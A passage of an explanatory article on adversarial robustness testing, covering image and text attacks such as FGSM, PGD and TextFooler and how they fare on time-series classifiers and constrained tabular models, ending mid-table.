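# Do robustness tests built for images and text work on tabular and time-series models?

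## What robustness tests do and what images and text let them assume

A robustness test measures how a trained model's predictions change when someone changes its inputs. Researchers developed most of these tests on image classifiers from about 2013 onwards and adapted them to text a few years later. Many models whose mistakes cost money or harm people's health work on other kinds of data, including tabular data and time series. In tabular data, each row is one record, such as a loan application, and each column is one attribute with its own unit and type, such as an income in dollars or a code for the loan's purpose. A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the hourly load on a power grid or the voltage trace of an electrocardiogram.

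In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) gathered five public datasets that illustrate how tabular models are used: screening credit requests, spotting botnet traffic, recognising malware, recognising phishing addresses and predicting which patients will survive intensive care. The tables range from 28 columns for the credit data to 24,222 for the malware data. Simonetto and colleagues describe adversarial robustness as a mature field in computer vision but little studied for tables.

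### Attacks, corruptions and sensitivity

An adversarial attack is a search for a small change to an input that makes the model err. The standard image example is from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence and changed its pixel values by 0.007 in GoogLeNet's own units, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

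For text, *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) describes a film review whose characters are "cast in impossibly contrived situations". When Jin, Jin and colleagues replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", a sentiment classifier's label for the review flipped.

A corruption benchmark tests models on inputs damaged in preset ways that do not depend on the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the best-known one, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to a standard set of photographs, each at five levels of severity. The mean corruption error summarizes the results in a single score relative to a baseline model. Corruption robustness is a model's average accuracy across all the corruptions in the benchmark, unlike adversarial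 robustness, which is its accuracy when an adversary picks the worst small change for that particular model.

Sensitivity analysis traces a model's output back to its inputs. A local analysis concerns one prediction. For example, a saliency map scores each pixel of a photograph by its estimated influence on the label. Jin and colleagues used a text version in their attack. They deleted each word of a sentence in turn, recorded how far the model's score for the correct label fell, and then replaced words, starting with those that caused the largest drops. On film reviews, the attack cut the accuracy of BERT, a language model from Google, to 11.5%. Replacing the same share of words at random left accuracy at 68.3%, which shows that the deletions had identified words that mattered to the model. A global analysis covers the whole range of inputs, and its best-known measures, Sobol indices, divide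 the variance of the output among the inputs.

### How an attack works within a budget

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to an input x, chosen by optimisation, that makes a model err while staying within a stated limit. That limit is the perturbation budget, ε, and for images researchers usually measure δ against it with a norm:

‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The inputs x + δ that satisfy ‖δ‖ ≤ ε form a "norm ball" around x. The max norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single element, so every pixel may change by up to ε at once. The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and ‖δ‖₀ is the number of elements changed.

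*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) adds two conditions to the definition. The input x + δ must belong to the domain of the task, because otherwise an attacker could cause errors using data that the model will never receive in practice. Its true label must also be the same as the label of x, because otherwise the model's changed answer might be correct.

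The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the true label, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The sign of the gradient ∇ₓL at each pixel shows whether raising or lowering that pixel's value would increase the loss. FGSM uses only the signs and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction.

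Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The projection Π returns the input to the norm ball whenever a step leaves it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

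Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Robust accuracy measured with a particular attack is an upper bound on the model's worst-case accuracy, because a stronger attack might cause the model to misclassify more inputs.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates perturbed inputs against the model during training and trains on them. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

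min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, and the outer part is ordinary training on the inputs the attack produces. Under attack, the paper's best networks were 89% accurate on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

Those results are for white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker, who has only the model's outputs, can use a transfer attack, computing the perturbation on their own model and trying it on the target. This often works because different models tend to misclassify the same perturbed inputs, but it is usually weaker than a white-box attack. Against transfer attacks, the same two networks kept accuracies of more than 95% and 64%.

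A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows, and more, so if a black-box attack does better, something is wrong with the evaluation. The likely cause is gradient masking, in which a model looks robust because its gradients are uninformative, though other attacks still succeed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Some cleaned up each image with a step that had no usable derivative. Athalye and colleagues ran that step as normal but computed the gradient as if it left the image unchanged. With this and related techniques, they broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Other warning signs they list include a one-step attack that beats a many-step attack, and an attack that may change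 the input without limit but still fails on some inputs. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues practised it showed none of these symptoms.

Progress since then has been slow, even on images. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness to norm-bounded perturbations a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved, and they consider the situation worse for large language models. Attackers can write any prompt, so no norm bound limits them. No formal rule defines which outputs count as harmful, and people have found stronger attacks by hand than automated search has.

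### A linear example

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain how changes too small to notice can add up to a wrong label. Such a model multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

An FGSM step moves each input up or down by ε, depending on the sign of its weight, so that every term shifts the score in the same direction. The total shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or ε · n · m for n inputs whose weights have an average size of m. The total therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each input changes by only ε.

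With ε = 0.1 and weights of size 0.05, the score for an MNIST digit, which has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, moves by 0.1 × 784 × 0.05 = 3.92. For a table with 28 columns, the width of the credit data in *Tabular Bench*, it moves by 0.1 × 28 × 0.05 = 0.14. If a logistic function turns the score into a probability, a shift of 3.92 lowers a 95% prediction to 27%, while a shift of 0.14 lowers it to 94%.

Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the terms cancel. The shift has mean zero and standard deviation ε · m · √n, which is 0.14 for the 784 pixels. The worst-case shift is therefore 28 times the typical shift for the image, but only about five times for the 28-column table. This is also why a good score on a corruption benchmark is such weak evidence that an image model can withstand attacks.

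This arithmetic suggests that small tables should be safer than images, which experiments on real tabular models can test. Until then, the conclusion is tentative. The comparison gives both models weights of the same size, but a model with only 28 inputs needs larger weights to reach equally confident scores. With weights of 1.4, the table's score would also move by 3.92. In addition, an ε of 0.1 has no meaning for a table until someone decides what a change of 0.1 is for an income or a postcode.

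The linear explanation is also in dispute for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the networks it tested behaved less linearly along the FGSM direction than along a random one, the opposite of what the explanation assumes. For linear models, the sum above is exact. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

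### What images allow and where text already departs from them

These definitions suit images partly because all pixels share one scale, so a single ε means the same thing everywhere in the picture. Goodfellow and colleagues could tie its size to the hardware because an 8-bit image discards any difference below 1/255 of the range, and a classifier should not react to a difference that small. Pixels can also change independently. Any combination of values within the range is still an image, so PGD can project back to the norm ball without checking whether the result is valid.

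Human perception determines whether a change to an image is small, and the norm only approximates that judgement. Mądry and colleagues chose the max norm to capture perceptual similarity but noted that fuller notions of similarity were still needed. The approximation fails badly at large budgets. Muthukumar and colleagues altered a photograph of a rose hip with noise, motion blur and stronger colours, each time with a max norm of 240/255, and the picture still showed a rose hip. Another change with the same norm turned it into a picture of a different class. This matters less at the tiny budgets common in attacks. A picture of a panda still shows a panda after every pixel is shifted by 0.007, so the original label remains correct and nobody has to relabel the attacked images. Finally, the usual image classifiers are neural networks that are differentiable with respect to the pixels, so FGSM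 and PGD can use the gradient they need.

Text breaks several of these assumptions. The classifiers are still differentiable networks, but words are discrete, so an attacker can't change one by a small amount ε. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) explains that applying a gradient step to the vector for a word often produces a vector that corresponds to no word at all. Words also have no common scale, and grammar limits which words can appear together. Because readers can see every change, researchers stopped requiring changes to be invisible. They now typically require that an attack preserve the meaning of the sentence, as *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) explains.

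TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, meets that requirement by substituting words. After ranking the words by the deletion test, the program looks up as many as 50 near-synonyms for the top word and keeps those with the same part of speech. A separate network then measures how similar each new sentence is to the old one, and the program discards candidates that score below a threshold. If one of the remaining candidates flips the label, the attack ends. Otherwise the program uses the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and moves to the next word. The attack doesn't need gradients. On Yelp reviews, it cut BERT's accuracy from 97.0% to 6.6% by changing about 14% of the words. Jin and colleagues report that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) instead derived rewriting rules from paraphrases generated by machine translation.

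It is less clear that the rewritten texts still mean the same thing. Jin and colleagues asked people to label original and altered film reviews, and the labels agreed in 92% of cases. *BERT is Robust!* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) instead showed crowd workers the individual substitutions, with a few words of context, and asked whether each preserved the meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions scored above "somewhat agree". Most attacks change several words, and every substitution has to preserve the meaning for the attack to do so. Hauser and colleagues therefore estimated that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks from four methods do not preserve meaning.

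The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a word swap can change a review's exact meaning without changing its sentiment label. Replacing "contrived" with "engineered", for example, changes the meaning slightly but leaves the review just as hostile. Hauser and colleagues undermine the claim that such swaps preserve meaning. The 92% is more direct evidence of how often the true label changed, though it comes from only 100 altered reviews.

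Hauser and colleagues also found that a robustness score depends on which changes the test accepts. BERT-Attack, one of the four methods, succeeded on 79% of news articles under its original rules. When they changed only the definition of an acceptable change, requiring each new word to have a similarity of at least 0.5 to the old one, it succeeded on 21% against the same classifier.

### Four questions for tables and time series

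A robustness test built for images or text may not even run on a tabular or time-series model. FGSM, for example, needs a gradient, and many of the strongest tabular models are ensembles of decision trees, whose output changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient.

The second question is whether the perturbed input could exist, since a method that runs may still produce impossible inputs. A gradient step can change the number of past defaults from 2 to 2.1, or change a loan's monthly instalment without changing its amount, interest rate or term. Domain constraints, the rules that every real record obeys, exclude such rows.

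Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 is easy to compute for a table, but it may not mean what it does for images, because nobody can confirm by eye that the change was small or that the right answer stayed the same. A measure can lose its meaning even for images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C tested how models cope with unfamiliar damage, but models trained on huge collections of web images have already seen blur and compression artefacts. A high score may now reflect familiarity as much as robustness.

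The last question is whether the conclusions about models and defences still hold. On images, many-step attacks beat one-step attacks, and adversarial training held up under scrutiny when most other defences failed. These are experimental findings about neural networks and pixels, not consequences of the definitions. Only experiments on models such as credit scorers and load forecasters can show whether the findings carry over to them.

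## Image attacks applied to time-series classifiers

Image attacks need almost no change to run on neural networks that classify time series. Such a network takes a whole series, for example a one-minute electrocardiogram, and returns a label. Like an image classifier, it takes real numbers as inputs, and its output is differentiable with respect to each of them. It is less clear whether the altered series could have come from a real sensor, or whether the limits used for image perturbations still keep the changes small.

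### FGSM on 85 datasets

Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues ran the first large test in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019). They used 85 datasets from the UCR archive, a public collection of labelled series that includes engine noise, household electricity use and the light spectra of foods. They trained a residual network (ResNet), a deep convolutional design borrowed from image recognition, on each dataset. The time-series version slides filters 3 to 8 steps long along the series instead of square filters across a picture.

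They attacked it with FGSM and the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start. They set ε to 0.1 because the image papers had used similar values. Researchers in this field usually rescale each series to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so an ε of 0.1 is usually a tenth of a standard deviation.

On average, FGSM lowered the network's accuracy by 43.2% and the iterative attack lowered it by 56.89%. The paper gives accuracies before and after the attacks for only a few datasets. On Ham, whose spectra distinguish Spanish from French dry-cured hams, the iterative attack cut accuracy from 80% to 21%. On Coffee, FGSM cut it from 100% to 50%, no better than guessing between Arabica and Robusta beans. The only dataset that resisted both attacks was the smallest, on which the network had overfitted and was only 30% accurate before the attacks.

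Short series were harder to attack. ItalyPowerDemand, whose series have only 24 values, was the second most resistant dataset. In the example from it that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues show, both attacks needed an ε of about 0.3 to fool the network. The linear model in the previous section predicts this, because each additional input adds to the total shift in the score. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because the datasets differ in much more than length. For example, three of the six most resistant were simulated.

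Series altered to fool the ResNet also lowered the accuracy of a fully convolutional network (FCN), by 38.2% with FGSM and 42.8% with the iterative attack. This was an easy test of whether attacks transfer between models, because the two networks had the same training data and similar designs, with filters of the same lengths and a final average over time.

Multi-step attacks usually change more predictions than single-step attacks on time series, as they do on images. In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) attacked three kinds of network on three two-class UCR datasets, with ε between 0.3 and 0.4. In eight of the nine combinations of network and dataset, a ten-step attack changed more predictions than FGSM, which takes a single step. The exception was an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a series one time point at a time, trained on power-consumption data. FGSM changed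 36.1% of its predictions and the ten-step attack changed 11.3%.

Athalye and colleagues listed a one-step attack beating a many-step attack as one of the warning signs of gradient masking. Baronov and colleagues also trained a separate network to generate perturbations, and its best multi-step version changed 67.4% of the same LSTM's predictions. The ten-step attack had therefore greatly overstated the LSTM's robustness, either because the LSTM's gradients were uninformative or because the attack's settings were poor.

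### Attacking a classifier that has no gradient

For many years the standard time-series classifier was not a neural network. It was the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new series the label of the most similar training series, with similarity measured by dynamic time warping (DTW). DTW compares two series after stretching them in time so that their shapes line up as well as possible. It fills in a table of cumulative costs, one cell at a time:

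C(i, j) = (xᵢ − zⱼ)² + min{ C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1) }

The value in the last cell is the DTW distance, although some authors take its square root. The series x = (0, 2, 0, 0) and z = (0, 0, 3, 0) each contain one spike, but the spike in z is one step later and one unit taller.

| | z₁ = 0 | z₂ = 0 | z₃ = 3 | z₄ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x₁ = 0** | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| **x₂ = 2** | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
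| **x₃ = 0** | 4 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| **x₄ = 0** | 4 | 4 | 13 | 1 |

The best path matches x₁ to both z₁ and z₂, then spike to spike, then the remaining zeros. This gives a DTW distance of 1, which comes entirely from the difference in spike height. Without stretching, the squared Euclidean distance is 2² + 3² = 13. A flat series (0, 0, 0, 0) is at distance 4 from x by either measure. The nearest neighbour of x is therefore the flat series under Euclidean distance and z under DTW.

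This classifier has no useful gradient, because small changes to a series usually leave its nearest neighbour the same. Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, got around the problem by attacking a copy. They collected the target's predictions on a set of series and trained a small neural network, the "student", to reproduce them. This is called distillation. They then trained a second network, the generator, to turn each series into an altered one that the student would assign to a chosen class. The generator's loss has two parts:

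L = β · (change to the series) + (distance of the student's output from the desired output)

A larger β favours smaller changes. To set the desired output, Karim and colleagues raised the chosen class's score to 1.5 times the student's current top score and rescaled all the scores to sum to 1. They then tested the altered series on the original classifier and counted a success only if that classifier had labelled the unaltered series correctly. In the black-box version, they used only the original classifier's predicted labels, on series that were not in its training data.

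Karim and colleagues tested the method on 42 UCR datasets against nearest-neighbour DTW and an FCN. They report that both classifiers were susceptible on all 42, meaning that the attack succeeded at least once on each dataset. On Trace, most versions of the attack failed completely until they chose a different target class. The black-box attack on the FCN succeeded exactly once on each of four other datasets, while the black-box attack on DTW succeeded 1,843 times on Wafer, a set of sensor recordings. These are counts rather than rates, so they cannot be compared between datasets of different sizes.

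Attack success rates can be compared between classifiers on the same dataset. On about three-quarters of the datasets, the black-box attack succeeded more often against DTW than against the FCN. The lack of a gradient therefore did not protect DTW, the older method. The FCN was more vulnerable only in the white-box setting, where the generator could train against it directly.

The changes were also large. Karim and colleagues penalized large changes through β but set no upper limit, and they report the mean squared change for each dataset. For the black-box attack on the FCN, the median across datasets is 0.12. If the series have a standard deviation of 1, a typical change at each time step is about 0.35 standard deviations. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues limited the change at each time step to an ε of 0.1, which keeps the mean squared change at or below 0.01.

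### Jagged changes on smooth curves

A change within ε = 0.1 may still be easy to see. FGSM shifts every time step by +ε or −ε, so the perturbation can jump by 2ε from one step to the next. This looks like faint grain in a photograph, but on a smooth curve it can look like a zigzag or a row of square steps. The max norm measures only the largest shift at any time step, so a zigzag and a gentle drift of the same height have the same size.

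*Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2020) applied projected gradient descent (PGD), an image attack, to a classifier of heart recordings. The classifier was a 13-layer convolutional network that had won a 2017 competition to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The competition's 8,528 recordings each came from a single pair of electrodes, as in a smartwatch, and lasted from 9 seconds to about a minute. The network was 88% accurate. PGD fooled it but left square waves in the trace that no heart would produce.

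They therefore built smoothness into the perturbation:

x′ = x + (1/m) · Σᵢ (θ ∗ Kᵢ)

Here θ is a raw perturbation, and θ ∗ Kᵢ replaces each value in θ with a weighted average of that value and its neighbours. The weights follow a bell curve. The attack averages the results for five curves of different widths, covering 5 to 19 time steps. PGD optimises θ instead of the series.

With equal weights over five steps, for example, a θ that alternates between +10 and −10 shrinks to one that alternates between +2 and −2, while a constant θ of +10 is unchanged. Jagged perturbations therefore lose most of their effect, and the optimiser has to find slowly varying ones that work. An average never exceeds the largest value in it, so the smoothed perturbation also stays within the original max-norm budget.

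The smoothed attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. The network's initial accuracy was 88%, which implies a robust accuracy of about 23%.

Two clinicians, one of them a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, then looked at 250 pairs of original and altered recordings and judged whether both belonged to the same class. On average they said yes for 246.5 pairs, so the original labels almost always remained correct. They also tried to pick out the altered recording in 100 pairs for each attack, a task where guessing would succeed 50% of the time. They succeeded 95% of the time with ordinary PGD but only 62% with the smoothed attack.

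This is some of the strongest evidence that adversarial perturbations of a time series can be effective and small in a meaningful sense, even though it comes from only two clinicians and one network. The perturbations also did not have to be exact. In one example, Han and colleagues made 1,000 versions of an altered recording by adding random noise and smoothing the result, and the network misclassified all of them.

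It is less clear how an attacker would use such a perturbation. According to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), the researchers acknowledged that a hacker would find it hard to repeat the attack on data from a real device.

### Replacing the norm

Smoothness suits heart traces, but some series naturally have many sharp peaks. Belkhouja and Doppa argue that norms are the wrong measure for time series in general. *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) includes evidence from WISDM, a dataset of human activities. Some WISDM series from different classes are within a Euclidean distance of 2 of each other, but FGSM and PGD needed a perturbation budget of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of the series. A budget that large can allow an attack to turn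 a series into a genuine example of another class. This does not prove that the attacks do so, because the gradient need not point towards such examples.

They instead limit the DTW distance. Computing it exactly at every step of an attack would be slow, so they fix a random alignment between the original and altered series and measure the change along it. The true DTW distance is the minimum over all alignments, so a series that stays within the limit along one alignment also stays within it under DTW. Different alignments also lead to different adversarial series. In the white-box setting, the attack succeeded for every input and every target class.

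Belkhouja and colleagues prove that a DTW limit allows every series that a squared Euclidean limit of the same size allows, and others too. This is because Euclidean distance matches each time step to its counterpart, which is one of the alignments available to DTW. They present this as an advantage, since it lets the attack find weaknesses that Euclidean attacks miss. But it also undermines part of their case, because if a Euclidean limit allows series that really belong to another class, a DTW limit of the same size allows them too. DTW can allow fewer of them only with a tighter limit, and the main support for that is a map of one dataset on which the classes separate more cleanly under DTW.

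DTW also ignores some differences that matter. In the example above, moving the spike by one step left the DTW distance at zero. Clinicians use the interval between beats to diagnose heart rhythms, so a change in timing that turns a regular rhythm into an irregular one could stay within a DTW limit.

Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, limit summary statistics instead. An altered series x′ is acceptable if

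|Sᵢ(x′) − Sᵢ(x)| ≤ εᵢ for every statistic Sᵢ

where the statistics are the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square and either skewness or kurtosis, which describe how lopsided and how heavy-tailed the values are. The attack succeeded on more than 70% of inputs in most tests on two sets of activity recordings. When Belkhouja and Doppa tried perturbations computed on a convolutional network against LSTMs, the success rate ranged from 5.7% to 89%, depending on the dataset.

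None of these statistics depends on the order of the values. The series (0, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2) have the same mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis, so a randomly shuffled series would always satisfy the limits. Belkhouja and Doppa considered autocorrelation, which does depend on order, but did not include it in the final set. In their plots for two datasets, the altered series mostly stayed at least as close to the originals as PGD's did, though the limits do not guarantee this. The clinicians' judgements in the electrocardiogram study are more direct evidence than DTW or the summary statistics that a series' label still applied after the attack.

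### Normalisation as a domain constraint

Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) show in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* how much a robustness score can depend on which perturbations are possible. They studied a convolutional network at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, that helps operators align crystals in the Large Hadron Collider. The crystals steer stray particles away from the beam. As a crystal rotates, two monitors record particle losses, and the network uses a window of these readings to classify whether the crystal is in position.

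Before a window reaches the network, software rescales each monitor's readings to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and adds zeros at the front to reach a fixed length. This creates a domain constraint, meaning that some inputs could not have come from any monitor signal. For example, if an attacker slightly raises one rescaled value and leaves the others alone, the mean is no longer 0. Standard attack software ignores this constraint and perturbs the rescaled values directly.

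Fink and colleagues built an attack that perturbs the raw signal and computes gradients through the rescaling. They also modelled the noise in two parts. One affects both monitors together, as beam fluctuations do, and may reach 10% of each monitor's standard deviation. The other is independent for each monitor and may reach 2%.

The network's ordinary accuracy was 93.9%. Its robust accuracy was 9.5% under a standard PGD attack on the rescaled values and 79.4% under the realistic attack. When Fink and colleagues checked the standard attack's perturbations against the real pipeline and noise limits, most failed, and robust accuracy rose to 76.7%. This is slightly below 79.4%, which suggests that the realistic attack missed some valid perturbations.

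Researchers commonly rescale each series, so attacks on UCR datasets may have the same flaw. The published averages are not enough to tell how much it matters there.

Fink and colleagues also considered that operators watch the network's output as the window slides along the signal, so a single wrong label might not mislead them. Because overlapping windows share readings, a realistic perturbation must change each shared reading in the same way in every window that contains it. On one recording, a single perturbation that met this condition changed the output from "channeling", meaning the crystal is aligned, to "partial well" across a run of consecutive windows.

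### Adversarial training

Belkhouja and Doppa object to norms mainly because of their effect on adversarial training. If an attack turns a series into a genuine example of another class, training on it with the old label teaches the network something false. In the DTW study, training on each of the Euclidean attacks lowered accuracy on clean data for at least one dataset. In the study of summary statistics, training on FGSM, PGD and a third image attack also lowered accuracy on clean data, and FGSM lowered it the most.

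Training on the DTW and statistical attacks, by contrast, often raised accuracy. With the DTW attack, accuracy on a set of heartbeat recordings rose from 70% to 75%. With the statistical attack, one network's accuracy on simulated control charts rose from 90% to 97%, and another's on measurements of chlorine in water rose from 83% to 96%.

These results fit the explanation that norm-based attacks produce wrong labels, but they do not establish it, because adversarial training often reduces clean accuracy on images too, where the labels are not in doubt. The DTW study's evidence of improved robustness is also limited, because Belkhouja and colleagues tested the retrained networks on perturbations that had fooled the original, undefended network. New perturbations computed against the retrained networks might fool them more often.

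Fink and colleagues trained their finished network further on PGD perturbations that respected their noise model. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 93.9% to 94.3%. Robust accuracy rose from 79.4% to 86.2% at the standard perturbation budget, and from 39.2% to 57.8% when they doubled it. They suggest that the perturbed windows acted as extra training data, since the dataset had only 1,689 labelled examples. They report that this further training worked better than adversarial training from the start. The perturbations were small relative to real sensor noise, so the original labels probably remained correct. However, the result comes from one network and one machine.

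## Attacks on tabular models that must respect the rules of the data

In the CERN study, the main constraint came from a single rescaling step. Other tables can have hundreds of rules, because their columns depend on one another when they describe the same loan, patient or web address. Obeying all of these rules often makes it harder for an attacker to change the model's prediction.

### Four kinds of domain constraint

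Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, sort domain constraints into four kinds: immutability, bounds, type and relations between columns.

An immutable column is one the attacker cannot change. In LCLD, a table of loans from the online lender Lending Club, 19 columns are immutable because the lender controls their values. Bounds are the lowest and highest values a column may take, which for LCLD are the extremes in the training data. A type constraint specifies whether a column holds continuous numbers, whole numbers or categories. A neural network usually receives a category as a group of columns, one for each possible value, where exactly one column must be 1 and the rest 0.

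Relations link columns. In a table of phishing addresses, the host name cannot be longer than the whole address, and an address that contains "http" must also contain a slash. A relation can also refer to the row's original values. For example, a botnet operator can add network connections to hide the botnet's traffic but cannot remove the ones it needs. The number of relations ranges from seven for the malware data to 360 for CTU-13, a table of botnet and ordinary traffic from a university network.

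### The loan example

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, give this relation for LCLD:

I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

Here I is the monthly instalment, L the loan amount, R the monthly interest rate and T the number of months. This is the standard formula for a loan repaid in equal instalments. For 10,000 dollars over 36 months at 1% a month, (1.01)³⁶ is 1.4308 and the instalment is 332.14 dollars. If the borrower asks for 9,500 dollars on the same terms, the instalment has to be 315.54 dollars.

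The same paper illustrates domain constraints with a simpler rule, that the credit amount equals the monthly payment times the number of months. This is true only for loans without interest. In this example, the 36 payments total about 11,957 dollars, so a test that used the simpler rule would reject a genuine loan.

A PGD step does not enforce either rule. Suppose loan amounts have a range of 40,000 dollars and instalments a range of 1,600, and a step moves each column by 1.25% of its range. If the model scores smaller loans and instalments as safer, the step lowers the amount by 500 dollars and the instalment by 20. The new row has a loan of 9,500 dollars and an instalment of 312.14. The model might approve it, but a 9,500-dollar loan on those terms would have a different instalment.

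A penalty measures how far a row is from satisfying a rule. For an equation, it is the absolute difference between the two sides, here |312.14 − 315.54| = 3.40. For a rule a ≤ b, it is max(0, a − b), so a 30-character host name in a 25-character address has a penalty of 5. The penalty for two rules joined by "and" is the sum of their penalties, and for two rules joined by "or" it is the smaller of the two. If a column must take a value from a list, the penalty is the distance to the nearest permitted value.

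A repair step restores the equation by recalculating the instalment from the other three columns, which gives 315.54 dollars. The row is now valid, but the instalment has fallen by 16.60 dollars instead of 20, so the model may reject the loan again.

### Constrained PGD

Most earlier attempts adapted image attacks to a few kinds of rule. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, list several, including FENCE, which updates columns in families that depend on each other. Simonetto and colleagues wanted an attack that would work on any table once someone had written down its rules. Their constrained PGD subtracts the penalties from the loss that PGD tries to increase:

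L(θ, x + δ, y) − Σᵢ penaltyᵢ(x + δ)

Each step then balances fooling the model against obeying the rules. Some penalties are hard to handle with gradients because they are not convex, so the attack leaves them out of the sum and uses a repair function for their rules instead.

They tested it on neural networks trained on LCLD and CTU-13. On the botnet data, ordinary PGD made the network misclassify every row, but none of the altered rows was valid. They then used a mathematical solver to move each altered row to a nearby valid one. The solver found a valid row every time, but the network classified all of these rows correctly.

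Constrained PGD did little better. On LCLD, it satisfied the rules for 61.68% of the rows and fooled the network on 22.03%, but did both for only 9.85%. On the botnet data, it never did both. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this failure to the 360 relations, whose penalty gradients can point in opposing directions.

### CAPGD, MOEVA and CAA

The 2024 attack, constrained adaptive PGD (CAPGD), starts with a step of 2ε and halves it at set checkpoints if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps improved the objective, or if the best value has stopped rising. Each move combines three-quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move. The attack runs once from the original row and once from a random point within the budget, in case the first run gets stuck among invalid rows. After every step, it recalculates any column that an equation defines, as in the loan example.

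Much of this comes from an image attack that Croce and Hein published in 2020. When Simonetto and colleagues removed one component at a time, the repair step mattered only on LCLD, where removing it raised one network's robust accuracy from 2.6% to 17.9%. Using fixed step sizes weakened the attack on all three datasets where it worked. On the intensive-care data, this raised one network's robust accuracy from 10.2% to 42.3%. The image attack's optimisation method thus also worked on tabular data and accounted for a large part of the gain.

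Simonetto and colleagues introduced MOEVA in 2021 as MoEvA2. It is a genetic search that needs only the model's predicted probabilities, so it also works on models without useful gradients. It begins with many copies of the original, valid row. In each generation, it combines blocks of columns from pairs of rows and changes some values at random, keeping immutable columns fixed and values within their bounds. It then compares the candidates on three measures: the model's score for the correct class, the distance from the original row and the total penalty. Candidates that no other candidate beats on all three have priority for the next generation. An invalid loan with a penalty of 3.40 can therefore remain among the candidates for a while if the model misclassifies it, and a later mutation may make it valid.

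The constrained adaptive attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then runs MOEVA on the rows CAPGD failed to break. On one phishing model, CAPGD took 1 second, MOEVA took 75 seconds and CAA took 17 seconds.

Simonetto and colleagues tested these attacks on five kinds of neural network for tables. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, which language models also use. RLN learns how strongly to restrain each weight, STG learns which columns to ignore, and VIME first trains on the columns without using the labels. The attack budget was a Euclidean distance of 0.5, which the next section examines. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for six of the 20 combinations of network and dataset.

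| Data and network | No attack | Constrained PGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| LCLD, RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| LCLD, STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
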